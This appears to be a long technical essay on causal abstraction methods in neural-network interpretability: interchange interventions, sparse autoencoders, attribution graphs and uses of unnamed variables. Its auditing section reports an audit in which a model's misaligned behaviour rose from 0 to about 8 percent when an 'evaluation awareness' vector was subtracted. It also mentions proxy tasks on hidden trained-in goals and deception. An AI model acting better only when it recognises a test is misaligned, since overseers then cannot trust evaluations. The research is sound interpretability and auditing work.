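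*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting the uncertainty in IIA. Researchers usually give IIA as a single number, although it depends on a sample of swaps and often on a search with random starting points. These precautions guard against high scores that come from chance or from the map alone. They help less when a trained network fits several models equally well, or when a swap has the right effect for the wrong reason.

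### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

Restricting maps to rotations doesn't exclude every misleading swap. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that a swap can change a network's answer by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to see how. For an input x, let

- a = x
- b = 0
- c = x
- output = 2 × b + c

The output is always x, which the network gets from c. Neuron a carries the input, but the rest of the network does not use it. Neuron b could affect the output, but it is always 0.

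A researcher uses 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input. She rotates a and b by 45 degrees, which gives one direction for their sum and another for their difference. She copies the sum from the source and keeps the difference from the base. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so a is 3 and b is 2. Neuron c is still 1.

| | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
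| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with the sum of a and b from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is now 5, as it should be if the direction held the network's copy of x, but the swap never changed the neuron that the network uses. The swap would succeed for every pair of inputs, including new ones, so neither a high IIA nor a test on new inputs would reveal the problem.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Alpaca study, replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, they argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than from a basic flaw in the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The example gives the second point some support. The direction carries x, and changing it changes the output in a regular way, so it is a causal variable if the definition requires only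 control, but not if the variable must be part of how the network produces its answers when nobody intervenes.

Researchers usually want the second kind of explanation, so they need a further check. One option is to remove from the direction any part that can't affect later layers. This removes a and leaves only b, which has the same value on every input, so swapping it does nothing. Another option is to hold the proposed variable fixed while the input changes. If the network depends on that variable, the output should not change. Here, keeping the sum of a and b at its base value while x goes from 1 to 5 gives a = 3, b = −2 and c = 5. The output stays at 1, so this check would miss the problem, and the first check is better.

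### Activations that no input produces

In the last example, the swap set b to 2, although b is 0 on every real input. More generally, an interchange intervention combines numbers from two real runs, and the network may never produce that combination on its own. The network's behavior after the swap may be irrelevant to how it normally works.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes between harmless departures from the normal range of activations, such as changes that later layers ignore, and harmful ones that activate hidden pathways. It proposes adding a penalty, applied during the search, to keep the altered activations close to natural ones.

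Researchers can't ban unusual combinations, because some predictions concern only those combinations. For example, units digits of 6 and 7 with no carry never occur in an ordinary sum, but researchers need that combination to distinguish a network that uses a carry from one that doesn't. The equality task is easier because an intervention can produce activations that also occur normally. Copying n1 and n2 in the toy network gave the activations 0, 1, 1, 0, the same as for the ordinary input square, triangle, triangle, square.

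Staying close to natural activations would help against dormant pathways, since b could no longer move far from 0. It wouldn't block the construction behind the theorem, though. A very small change in activations usually leaves a network's answer the same, so natural activations that give "yes" usually have many points close to them that also give "yes". The map could send every combination that needs a "yes" to one of these points.

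### Several models for one network

Even with a legitimate map, more than one explanation may fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that one algorithm could align with several subspaces. They also found multiple explanations for random networks.

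Some of this variety is harmless, since the model with B1 alone is compatible with the model that has both B1 and B2. Incompatible explanations are a problem.

Redundancy is a common source of incompatible explanations. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher tests an explanation by switching off everything it leaves out, A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't decide between A and B, because they are equally small and play identical roles.

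Interventions on single nodes do help. Suppose the input is 0 and the researcher sets one node to 1:

| Explanation | Predicted output with A set to 1 | Predicted output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both nodes gets both predictions right. Setting A to 1 is the same as copying it from a run with the input 1, so an interchange intervention would have shown which explanation was right. This is an advantage of IIA over tests that only switch parts off. But the example is easy because we know where the two pathways are. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only on some inputs, and a researcher who doesn't suspect it won't know which intervention would reveal it.

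IIA also scores one proposed explanation at a time. If one model scores 95 percent, an incompatible model with a different map could score 95 percent too, and only testing that model would show it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude from this, in *Position*, that a set of experiments usually supports a class of explanations that it can't tell apart. They recommend that researchers describe the class and say which further experiments would narrow it down, instead of presenting one member as the answer. For example, if changing a model's activations makes it refuse requests, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

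Someone who believes that each network runs one true algorithm can accept all of this. They too need evidence that singles out that algorithm, so they have the same reason to test rival models and look for interventions on which the models' predictions differ.

### Why familiar models need the same checks

Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies to all algorithms for a task, whether or not a person would recognise them. With an unrestricted map, the comparison of a price with its lower bound could score 100 percent in a suitable network, and so could an arbitrary grouping of prices and bounds that matches no human concept. Using human concepts in a hand-written model therefore doesn't make this test easier or harder to pass.

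In the equality task, "the first pair matches" and "the first object is a triangle" are equally easy to understand, but models built on them scored very differently under the non-linear maps. The model built on the first idea did well even in an untrained network. The model built on the second did no better than chance in a trained network, even though that network seems to contain the information. The difference probably came from how hard each map was to learn.

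Familiar variables can make a weak result too persuasive. A reader who sees a score of 95 percent next to "the first pair matches" already has a plausible explanation. If the label were "V17", the reader would probably ask about the map, the random networks and the rival models. Those questions are just as necessary for B1, because a high score may come from the map, and a model can be easy to understand even if the network doesn't work that way.

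## Can the variables be found without specifying them by hand?

DAS can only find a variable that someone has proposed, so a researcher who searches OthelloGPT for "black disc" will not find "my disc" without thinking of it first. Mueller and colleagues cite this case as a reason to search without a hypothesis. Several methods do this, and they differ in what they assume about the network, what they return, and how much work people must do afterwards.

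### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning defines a variable by its effects, before anyone has named it. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) developed the method for images that influence some behaviour, such as a person's answer or the firing of a neuron. Two images belong to the same causal class if showing the subject either one makes the behaviour equally likely. The variable's value is the class an image belongs to.

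In their running example, a hidden cause adds a vertical bar to the image and also makes the behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar itself makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the behaviour has a baseline probability of 0.1, the hidden cause is present half the time and adds 0.4, and a horizontal bar adds 0.3.

| The image contains | Probability when we only observe the image | Probability when we put the image there |
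|---|---|---|
| no bars | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| a vertical bar | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a horizontal bar | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If we observe a vertical bar in an image, we can infer that the hidden cause is present, but a bar we paint in ourselves is no evidence of it, so the hidden cause adds 0.2 on average whichever image we use. The last column contains only two values, so there are two causal classes. A program could sort images into these classes without using the concept of a bar. Someone could then look through the sorted images, notice that every image in one class has a horizontal bar, and name the variable.

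Observation alone gives four classes in this example. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, barring an exact coincidence, each causal class consists of whole observational classes. A researcher therefore needs to experiment on only one image from each of the four classes. The coincidence would occur if a horizontal bar also added 0.4. Images with either bar alone would then have an observed probability of 0.5, although only the horizontal bar has an effect.

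In a test on images like these, they trained a small network to make the smallest change to an image that would switch the behaviour. At first, almost 40 percent of its changes failed. They added the results to the training data, and after twenty rounds of this only about 6 percent failed. By then the network added or removed horizontal bars and ignored vertical ones.

The same idea works on the toy network for the equality task. For any values of n3 and n4, the network gives the same answer whether n1 and n2 are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the opposite answer if they are (0, 0). Grouping these states by their effects gives the two values of B1 without anyone having to mention sameness. But someone has to decide to consider n1 and n2 together. If we instead group the states of the whole first layer by their effect on the answer, we get a variable whose only values are "yes" and "no", which is the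 overly abstract variable that Franklin-Hall warned about.

The low-level states may also not form useful groups. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) points out that the high-level causes may be barely coarser than the low-level states, so whether a system has simple high-level causes is an empirical question. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) assumes a finite number of high-level states so that a clustering algorithm can find them. In a large network, two sets of activations will seldom have exactly the same effects, so a researcher has to decide how similar their effects must be to group them together.

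### Sparse autoencoders

Most searches without a hypothesis start from the activations rather than their effects. Sparse autoencoders, one of the methods in MIB, learn their features by trying to rebuild the original activations from them. A common version, which *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies to image models, uses ReLU:

features = ReLU(W × activations + b)

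reconstruction = D × features + c

Training adjusts the tables W and D and the lists b and c to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features. Each column of D is a direction in the activations, and the matching feature measures how much of that direction is present.

The penalty can determine which variables the autoencoder finds. Suppose two neurons have the activations (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations perfectly with 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 units of the third. If the penalty is the sum of the feature activations, it is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. That is the right choice if the network has one variable there. If it has two variables that often occur together, such as "red" and "square",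 the autoencoder may return one feature for "red square" instead of a feature for each.

The features come without names, so a person or a language model labels each one by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing a description. Mueller and colleagues call this laborious and expensive, and they cite evidence that such descriptions often have low precision and recall. A label such as "names of cities" may cover inputs that don't activate the feature and miss others that do.

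This procedure doesn't measure how a feature affects the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore call autoencoders largely correlational and say that researchers need to intervene on the features afterwards to find out which ones matter for a task. MIB ran such a test and found that autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

#### Different runs, different features

If an autoencoder found the network's own variables, training it twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30 percent of them. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK autoencoders, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features.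 Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

A feature that appears in only one run could still have a real effect, because two runs can divide the same information into different features, as with the positions and midpoint of the two particles. But appearing in one run is little reason to call it *the* variable.

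#### Features in random networks

Readable features also appear in networks that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights gave features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, according to the summary in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The features from random networks tended to be simple, though, and many responded to one particular token.

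Random layers preserve much of what was already in the input, as in the tests on parts of speech, so their features can have easy labels such as "active on the word *bank*". *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* compared features from a randomised Pythia-70m with features from the original and found little similarity. Training therefore changes the features, but a score for how easy they are to label may not reflect the change.

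### Attribution graphs

A list of features isn't yet a causal model, because it leaves out how they affect one another. Attribution graphs, such as the ones Anthropic's researchers used to study addition, supply these connections for a single prompt:

1. Train features that can stand in for some of the network's layers, and run the prompt through this substitute.
2. Add error terms that make up the difference between the substitute and the real network.
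3. Compute how strongly each active feature pushes each later feature and the output.
4. Remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features that seem to play the same role, and name each group.

Researchers do the last step largely by judgement. One might combine "ends in 5" and "ends in 15" while another keeps them separate, so their explanations of the same graph would look different. The error terms have effects but no interpretation, so a graph that relies heavily on them explains little. Since each graph covers one prompt, a researcher who wants a high-level model has to work out what many graphs have in common, then test that model by intervening on the original network.

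### Splitting weights and contributions

Unlike the methods above, which look for variables, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for mechanisms. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the network's parameters (its weights and biases) into components, each with as many numbers as the network has parameters. The components are trained to give the shortest description of the network's behaviour on each input.

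Suppose a network adds two numbers when the input has a plus sign and multiplies them when it has a times sign. If one component does the adding and another the multiplying, each input needs only one of them, so the description for that input is short. The method uses attribution techniques to estimate which components an input needs. These techniques take less computation than removing components one by one.

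A component of this sort might implement B1's mechanism, which compares the first two shapes. The researcher would still have to find out what values it takes as input, what it outputs, and whether "same" is a good description. So a researcher who looks for mechanisms still has to do the naming, but at a later stage.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, keep the sparse autoencoder but change what goes into it. Their method, CODEC, uses each neuron's contribution to the output in place of its activation. One simple measure of contribution is

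contribution = activation × gradient

where the gradient is how fast the output changes as the activation changes. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of −2 contributes −6. A very active neuron with a gradient of zero contributes nothing, although an ordinary autoencoder would spend effort on reconstructing it.

They mainly used a more elaborate measure, Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over several steps. They applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images. The target was whichever class the network scored highest, so training the autoencoder required no labels. It returned "modes", which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. (A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.)

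Contribution modes matched image classes better than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers. For the class "black widow", removing the 2 percent of channels that two modes picked out greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class and left its accuracy on others largely intact. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes also identified the important channels more reliably than activation modes did. The advantage over activations remained in a vision transformer, but removing channels worked less well there than in ResNet-50. For language models, Melander and colleagues have so far studied only how the method scales.

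They describe contributions as a direct causal measure. Mueller and colleagues are stricter and count gradient methods as approximations, because a gradient estimates the effect of a change without making it. On that view, the causal evidence comes from removing the channels. That test also relied on people, because the researchers chose modes by their correlation with classes that people had already named. They would have passed over a mode that matched no class, however large its effect.

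On average, the autoencoders explained 85 percent of the variance in contributions and 84 percent of the variance in activations. Those are good reconstructions, but the Jacobian lens results showed that a small share of the variance can have large effects.

### Learning the whole high-level model

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the variables and their mechanisms together, using only measurements of the low-level system. According to their review, most earlier methods for learning abstractions need data from both the low-level and the high-level model, so they don't help someone without a high-level model.

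#### The low-rank assumption

They assume that many neurons affect later neurons only through a few hidden summaries, called factors. In the toy network, the second layer depends on the first only through two factors, d1 = n1 + n2 and d2 = n3 + n4. In the table, 1 means the neuron on the left affects the neuron at the top.

| | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| n2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
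| n3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There are only two different rows, and two factors reproduce the whole table. The first receives n1 and n2 and feeds m1, m2 and m3. The second receives n3 and n4 and feeds m1, m2 and m4. In general, the assumption is that the table of connections, A, breaks down into two narrower tables:

A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ

Q records which neurons feed each factor, and R records which neurons each factor feeds. The symbol ⋄ means that one neuron affects another if it feeds at least one factor that feeds the other. The table has low rank if it needs fewer factors than there are neurons.

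#### What they prove

Their first theorem is that if the factors are known, a model containing only the factors is an exact transformation of the network, whatever the distribution of inputs. The interventions it uses are fairly permissive. Fixing n1 at 1, for example, corresponds to changing the rule for d1 from n1 + n2 to 1 + n2, which rewrites a mechanism instead of setting a variable to a constant. Earlier, operations of this kind made the re-carved circuit equivalent to the original. The theorem therefore can't determine which factors to prefer, and Saulus and colleagues note that one could split a factor in two without affecting any neuron.

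They rule out such alternatives by requiring each factor to have anchors. An in-anchor is a neuron that feeds that factor and no other, and an out-anchor is a neuron fed only by that factor. In the toy network, n1 is an in-anchor for d1 and m3 is an out-anchor. If every factor has at least one of each, there is only one way to break down the table, apart from the order of the factors. Learning the table itself from data requires further assumptions, including that every common cause is measured.

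The values of the factors are harder to determine, because any reversible relabelling of a factor leaves the neurons unchanged. If each factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, the only possible relabellings are rescaling and shifting. A weighted sum would be enough for the toy network, since B1 equals 1 − d1. A final theorem bounds the mismatch between the two levels if the learned mechanisms are smooth enough, and this bound shrinks as training improves the fit.

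The anchor condition is looser than constructive abstraction, which assigns each neuron to at most one variable, but it still excludes simple cases. In the network that computes "p and q", both hidden neurons depend on both inputs. If the factors are p and q, neither factor has an out-anchor, although a rotation of 20 degrees separates them perfectly.

#### What they tested

Saulus and colleagues first generated artificial systems with known factors and measured the correlation between each true factor and its best match among the learned ones. The correlation averaged 0.83 across the 13 settings where a perfect score of 1 was possible. To see how much of this score came from finding the right factors rather than mixtures of them, they rotated the factors at random and measured again. In one setting with 64 variables and six factors, rotation lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.69 or less. In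 a smaller setting with 16 variables and three factors, the score was 0.73, and rotating the true factors still gave 0.68.

They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. They recorded the activations of the 96 hidden neurons and set the number of factors to three. One of the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects non-linear relations, divisibility by 6 scored 0.55 and divisibility by 3 scored 0.32, while irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 5 or 7, scored at most 0.14.

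The irrelevant properties are an easy comparison because they have nothing to do with the answer. Even a factor that only tracked the answer would correlate more strongly with divisibility by 2 or 3 than with them. For whole numbers drawn evenly, the answer has a correlation of about 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The 0.80 is therefore evidence that the networks represent divisibility by 2, but the 0.32 is no evidence that they represent divisibility by 3. As Saulus and colleagues say, the networks may be using some other strategy that works only for numbers up to a million.

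Nobody has yet changed one of these factors and checked whether the network's answer changes as the learned model predicts. Until someone does, the factors in the divisibility networks are only candidates for causal variables. Saulus and colleagues leave this test to future work, along with choosing the number of factors, which the researcher currently has to know. They evaluated the factors by comparing them with concepts they had chosen, so a factor that perfectly carried out an unfamiliar strategy would have scored poorly.

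### Letting a language model write the drafts

Another way to avoid writing causal models by hand is to have language models propose hypotheses and use DAS to check them, as Mueller and colleagues suggest. They cite Qiu and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can generate hypotheses, and Shaham and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can help people interpret neurons by refining hypotheses about them. Neither study measured how often causal models drafted by language models pass interchange intervention tests, and the proposal depends on that rate.

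A language model could produce far more rival causal models than a researcher would, which would help with problems like the coincidence in the carry example. But it learned from human writing, so its first drafts will probably resemble ours. For addition, it would probably propose a carry, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described how it adds. Revising the draft after failed swaps might lead it to less familiar variables.

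Testing many drafts also makes false successes more common. If each wrong draft independently has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 will pass. A useful success rate would count only drafts that also pass on inputs nobody used to write, revise or select them.

### Assumptions without human concepts

These methods are appealing partly because they might describe a network in its own terms, without human bias. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this goal the "Theory-Free Ideal" and argue that it is unattainable. They cite a result by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that, in general, no unsupervised method can separate the underlying variables in data without some assumption about their structure. Each method in this section makes such an assumption, and each assumption would mislead in some cases.

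| Method | Main assumption | A case that could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal feature learning | States fall into a limited number of classes with equal effects | Effects that vary smoothly from state to state |
| Sparse autoencoders | A few linear features are active at a time | Two variables that usually occur together |
| Parameter decomposition | Each input needs only a few components | Two mechanisms that every input uses |
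| CODEC | A few patterns of contribution recur, and gradients measure them well | A backup neuron that matters only when another fails |
| Unsupervised abstraction discovery | A known, small number of factors, each with anchors | Variables that share all their neurons |

Even the details of an autoencoder's design can introduce assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a TopK autoencoder discards the more weakly active features, which assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important.

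The argument refutes the claim that these methods are free of assumptions, but it doesn't show that they depend on human concepts. The assumption that few features are active at once is about the form of the variables, unlike the claim that the network computes a carry, which is about their content. An assumption about form can be true or false even of variables that nobody could name, so a method that makes one can still return variables that no researcher would have thought of.

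In practice the separation is less clear, because researchers choose some assumptions for people's benefit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people may adopt an assumption because it fits the data or because it makes the results easier to understand. Sparsity could serve either purpose. If its main advantage is readability, then the training penalty has introduced a preference for human concepts, and the features will look more familiar than the network's variables are.

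Researchers can test for this by varying the penalty, the number of features and the random starting point, and checking which variables keep appearing. They can also compare sparse features with less readable directions from the same layer, using the same interventions on new inputs. If the less readable directions predict the network's behaviour better, they are better causal variables than the sparse features.

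## What can be done with variables that nobody understands?

A search may find a direction in a network's activations that has a regular effect on the output, even though nobody can say what it stands for. How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the direction.

| Purpose | Is a causal effect enough? |
|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Probably, if the variable goes wrong when the network does |
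| Steering | Yes, for the behaviour that someone has measured |
| Editing | Only if the editor can separate what should change from what shouldn't |
| Finding faults | Enough to detect a fault, but not to diagnose it |
| Auditing | No |
| Informing users | No |
| Scientific understanding | No, but it can be a start |

### Predicting errors on new inputs

Huang and colleagues used causal variables to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The five tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, comparing a price with two bounds, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction. They tested familiar prompts first, then prompts with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different currency.

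Their first method, counterfactual simulation, is an interchange intervention with the new input as the source. In the names task, the variable is the position of the correct name, first or second. The researchers copy the activations that encode this variable from the new sentence into runs on several sentences that the network gets right. If the new sentence calls for the first name, each of those runs should now produce its own first name. The more often the runs produce the expected name, the more likely the network is to answer the new sentence correctly.

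The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the variable's values, then uses the classifier's confidence in the most likely value as the score. A low score means the activations lie between the usual values or far from all of them.

The baselines were the network's confidence (the probability it assigns to its output) and probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

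| Task and change | Network's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on the last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names, new language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |
| Facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
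| Instructions, new wording | 97% to 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, and on prices the last-token probe beat it, 0.96 to 0.91. The price result in the table depends on a rule for reading the answer out of the text. A version that used only the probabilities of the first few tokens scored 0.62, no better than confidence.

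All the variables came from hand-written models in earlier studies, so the experiment doesn't show that unnamed variables would work as well. But neither method relies much on the names. In the simplest case, where the input sets one variable and that variable sets the output, counterfactual simulation only checks whether copying the variable from one run to another also transfers the network's own answer. It could do this for a variable called "V17". Value probing needs labels for the variable's values, but "1" and "2" would be enough. The names were useful earlier, when someone had to think of a variable to look for.

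Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these activations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### Detecting a fault and diagnosing it

An alarm needs only a reliable correlation, not a causal variable. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small probes that detected errors in three-digit addition with over 90 percent accuracy. The probes also worked on word problems that need only addition, and the researchers used them to make the model redo suspect steps.

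A hospital might use a language model to calculate doses and find that a direction in the model, V17, is usually high when the dose is wrong. The hospital could send every answer with a high V17 to a pharmacist, which would prevent harm even if nobody knew why it worked. An auditor who later investigates the errors would need to find their cause. The model may have misread the patient's weight, confused milligrams with micrograms, or used an old guideline. Each fault needs a different repair, but V17 is high in all three cases, so the auditor can't use it alone to choose the right one.

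Without knowing what V17 tracks, the hospital also can't predict where the alarm will stop working. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a direction that predicts whether a model will answer a factual question correctly, using only the question. The direction did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, no matter how many examples the researchers used to find it.

A variable's name can be misleading. *COMPASS* (2026) computes a "correctness direction" as the difference between a model's average activations on problems it gets right and on those it gets wrong. In its data, right answers mostly began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, so a direction found this way could partly track how an answer begins. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) therefore separates the question of whether a direction predicts correctness from the question of whether pushing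 the activations along it improves the model's reasoning.

An auditor can learn more from more specific variables. Sun and colleagues could decode both the model's answer and the correct answer from the activations, even when the model was wrong. If the two answers differ only in the tens digit, the auditor at least knows which part of the sum to investigate.

### Control without understanding

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more requests. Joshi and colleagues call such a vector only a control handle, because it may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the network doesn't normally use.

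The three-neuron network from the section on misleading swaps shows the difference. Its output is 2 × b + c, where b is 0 on every input and neuron a has no effect.

| Added to (a, b, c) | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | +4 |
| (7, 2, 0) | +4 |
| (0, 0, 4) | +4 |

Any of these vectors can raise the output by 4. But it would be wrong to conclude from the first vector that the network computes its answer with b, because only c carries the input to the output.

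*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in two language models and for five traits. Vectors that pointed in different directions had indistinguishable effects on behaviour, even with more varied prompts, but they could still be used to control it.

People can predict when steering will work without knowing what a vector means. A common way to make a steering vector is to take pairs of prompts with and without some behaviour and average the differences between their activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, steering worked better and fewer inputs shifted in the opposite direction from the one intended.

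As evidence that a vector is a variable the network uses, Joshi and colleagues would want it to keep working on other kinds of input and to affect only a narrow part of the activations. Ideally, it would also fit into a causal abstraction, so that researchers could predict the effect of combining it with other interventions. Someone who only wants the model to give fewer rude answers doesn't need most of this evidence, but she still has to check for side effects, and she can only check for those she thinks of.

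### Editing one thing and leaving the rest

Editing is more demanding than steering because it should change one fact without changing related facts. Joshi and colleagues propose that steering may need only the right subspace, while editing needs the individual variables within it.

Suppose a network stores a city's country and language as two numbers, c and l, but a search returns u = c + l and v = c − l. These span the same plane as c and l, so a researcher can still steer both attributes. To raise c by 2 without changing l, she has to raise u and v by 2 each. If she raises only u by 2, c and l both go up by 1.

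She could work this out by trying edits and checking which country and language the network then gives. She can do this without naming u or v, but she has to understand the facts she is checking. She should also word the questions in several ways, since Joshi and colleagues cite edits whose effects disappeared when someone paraphrased the question.

### Auditing

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for "evaluation awareness", the rate rose to about 8 percent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

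The team presents this as evidence that partial understanding can be enough, which seems right. But the result would mean much less if the researchers had known the vector only as V17, because the model might have been hiding bad behaviour during tests, or the vector might have disturbed the model and caused bad behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show. The first explanation casts doubt on the original test results, while the second is a fact about the intervention. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of the work.

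Auditors who look for shortcuts in image models also need named variables. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) start with a list of concepts and estimate how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains, given the others and the outcome. To test the method, they inserted a microscope lens into up to 90 percent of the melanoma images used to train skin-cancer classifiers. In the final layer, the lens's share of the explained variation rose from about 0 to 43 percent as the classifiers came to rely on it.

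They also audited a classifier trained on images without the lens, using test images in which the lens and melanoma often occurred together. ICON gave the lens less than 1 percent in the last two layers, while a linear probe gave it up to 12 percent. In a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60 percent accuracy, ICON pointed to sex as a shortcut. Researchers can follow this up by balancing the sexes in the data.

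ICON also reports how much variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large unexplained share may mean that the model uses a shortcut nobody listed, or that it stores a listed concept non-linearly. Like V17 in the hospital, this figure gives auditors a reason to keep looking but doesn't identify what they should look for. A small share doesn't prove that the model is safe, because ICON measures variation rather than the effect of an intervention.

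### Explanations for users

A user often needs variables that match concepts she already has. An auditor can spend a month learning a new variable, but a pilot deciding whether to take over from an autopilot may have only seconds.

Explanations that use familiar concepts can still mislead. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, give the example of a bird classifier that outputs "has red plumage" for every cardinal but bases its prediction on the crest. Their system, CCW-Net, keeps a trained network fixed and adds a final stage whose output depends only on named concepts. For an aircraft following another in formation, the concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, which pilots use. Training penalises the added stage if absent concepts affect the output, if the present ones aren't enough to produce the expert's action, or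 if their separate effects don't add up to their total effect.

The table gives the share of the effect on the output that comes from concepts that are present.

| Task | CCW-Net | Earlier concept-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 33.1% |
| Bird species | 91.3% | 41.6% |

For aircraft and driving, the earlier system identified the concepts with at least 90 percent accuracy but did no better than if they all had equal effects. Much of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture. It scored 88.1 percent on aircraft and 87.5 on driving without the causal training, and the bird version had no causal training. The concept labels also matter. When 10 percent of the aircraft concept labels were wrong, the share fell from 97 to 72 percent, while the accuracy of the concepts barely changed.

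These explanations accurately describe the new final stage, but not how the original network made its decisions. The scores also measure only the system, so they don't show whether pilots understand the explanations or make better decisions with them.

### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

The Google DeepMind team no longer aims mainly to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now judges methods by "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal. The team changed its approach partly because it had expected classifiers built on the features of sparse autoencoders to generalise better to new kinds of input, and they mostly didn't. Improvements in reconstruction error had not indicated this.

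On this approach, an unnamed variable is as good as a named one if it works for the task. But the task can itself involve understanding the model. For example, one proxy task is to discover a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and another is to find a minimal change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends aiming for full understanding. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by switching settings until it works, which gives no idea when the software will break again. Joshi and colleagues make the related objection that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

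A commenter on Gao's post replies that no person could keep all the detail of a large network in mind, and that even a reliable answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but points to progress. An earlier explanation of the names task in GPT-2 needed over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the newer explanations are of models trained from scratch to be easy to interpret.

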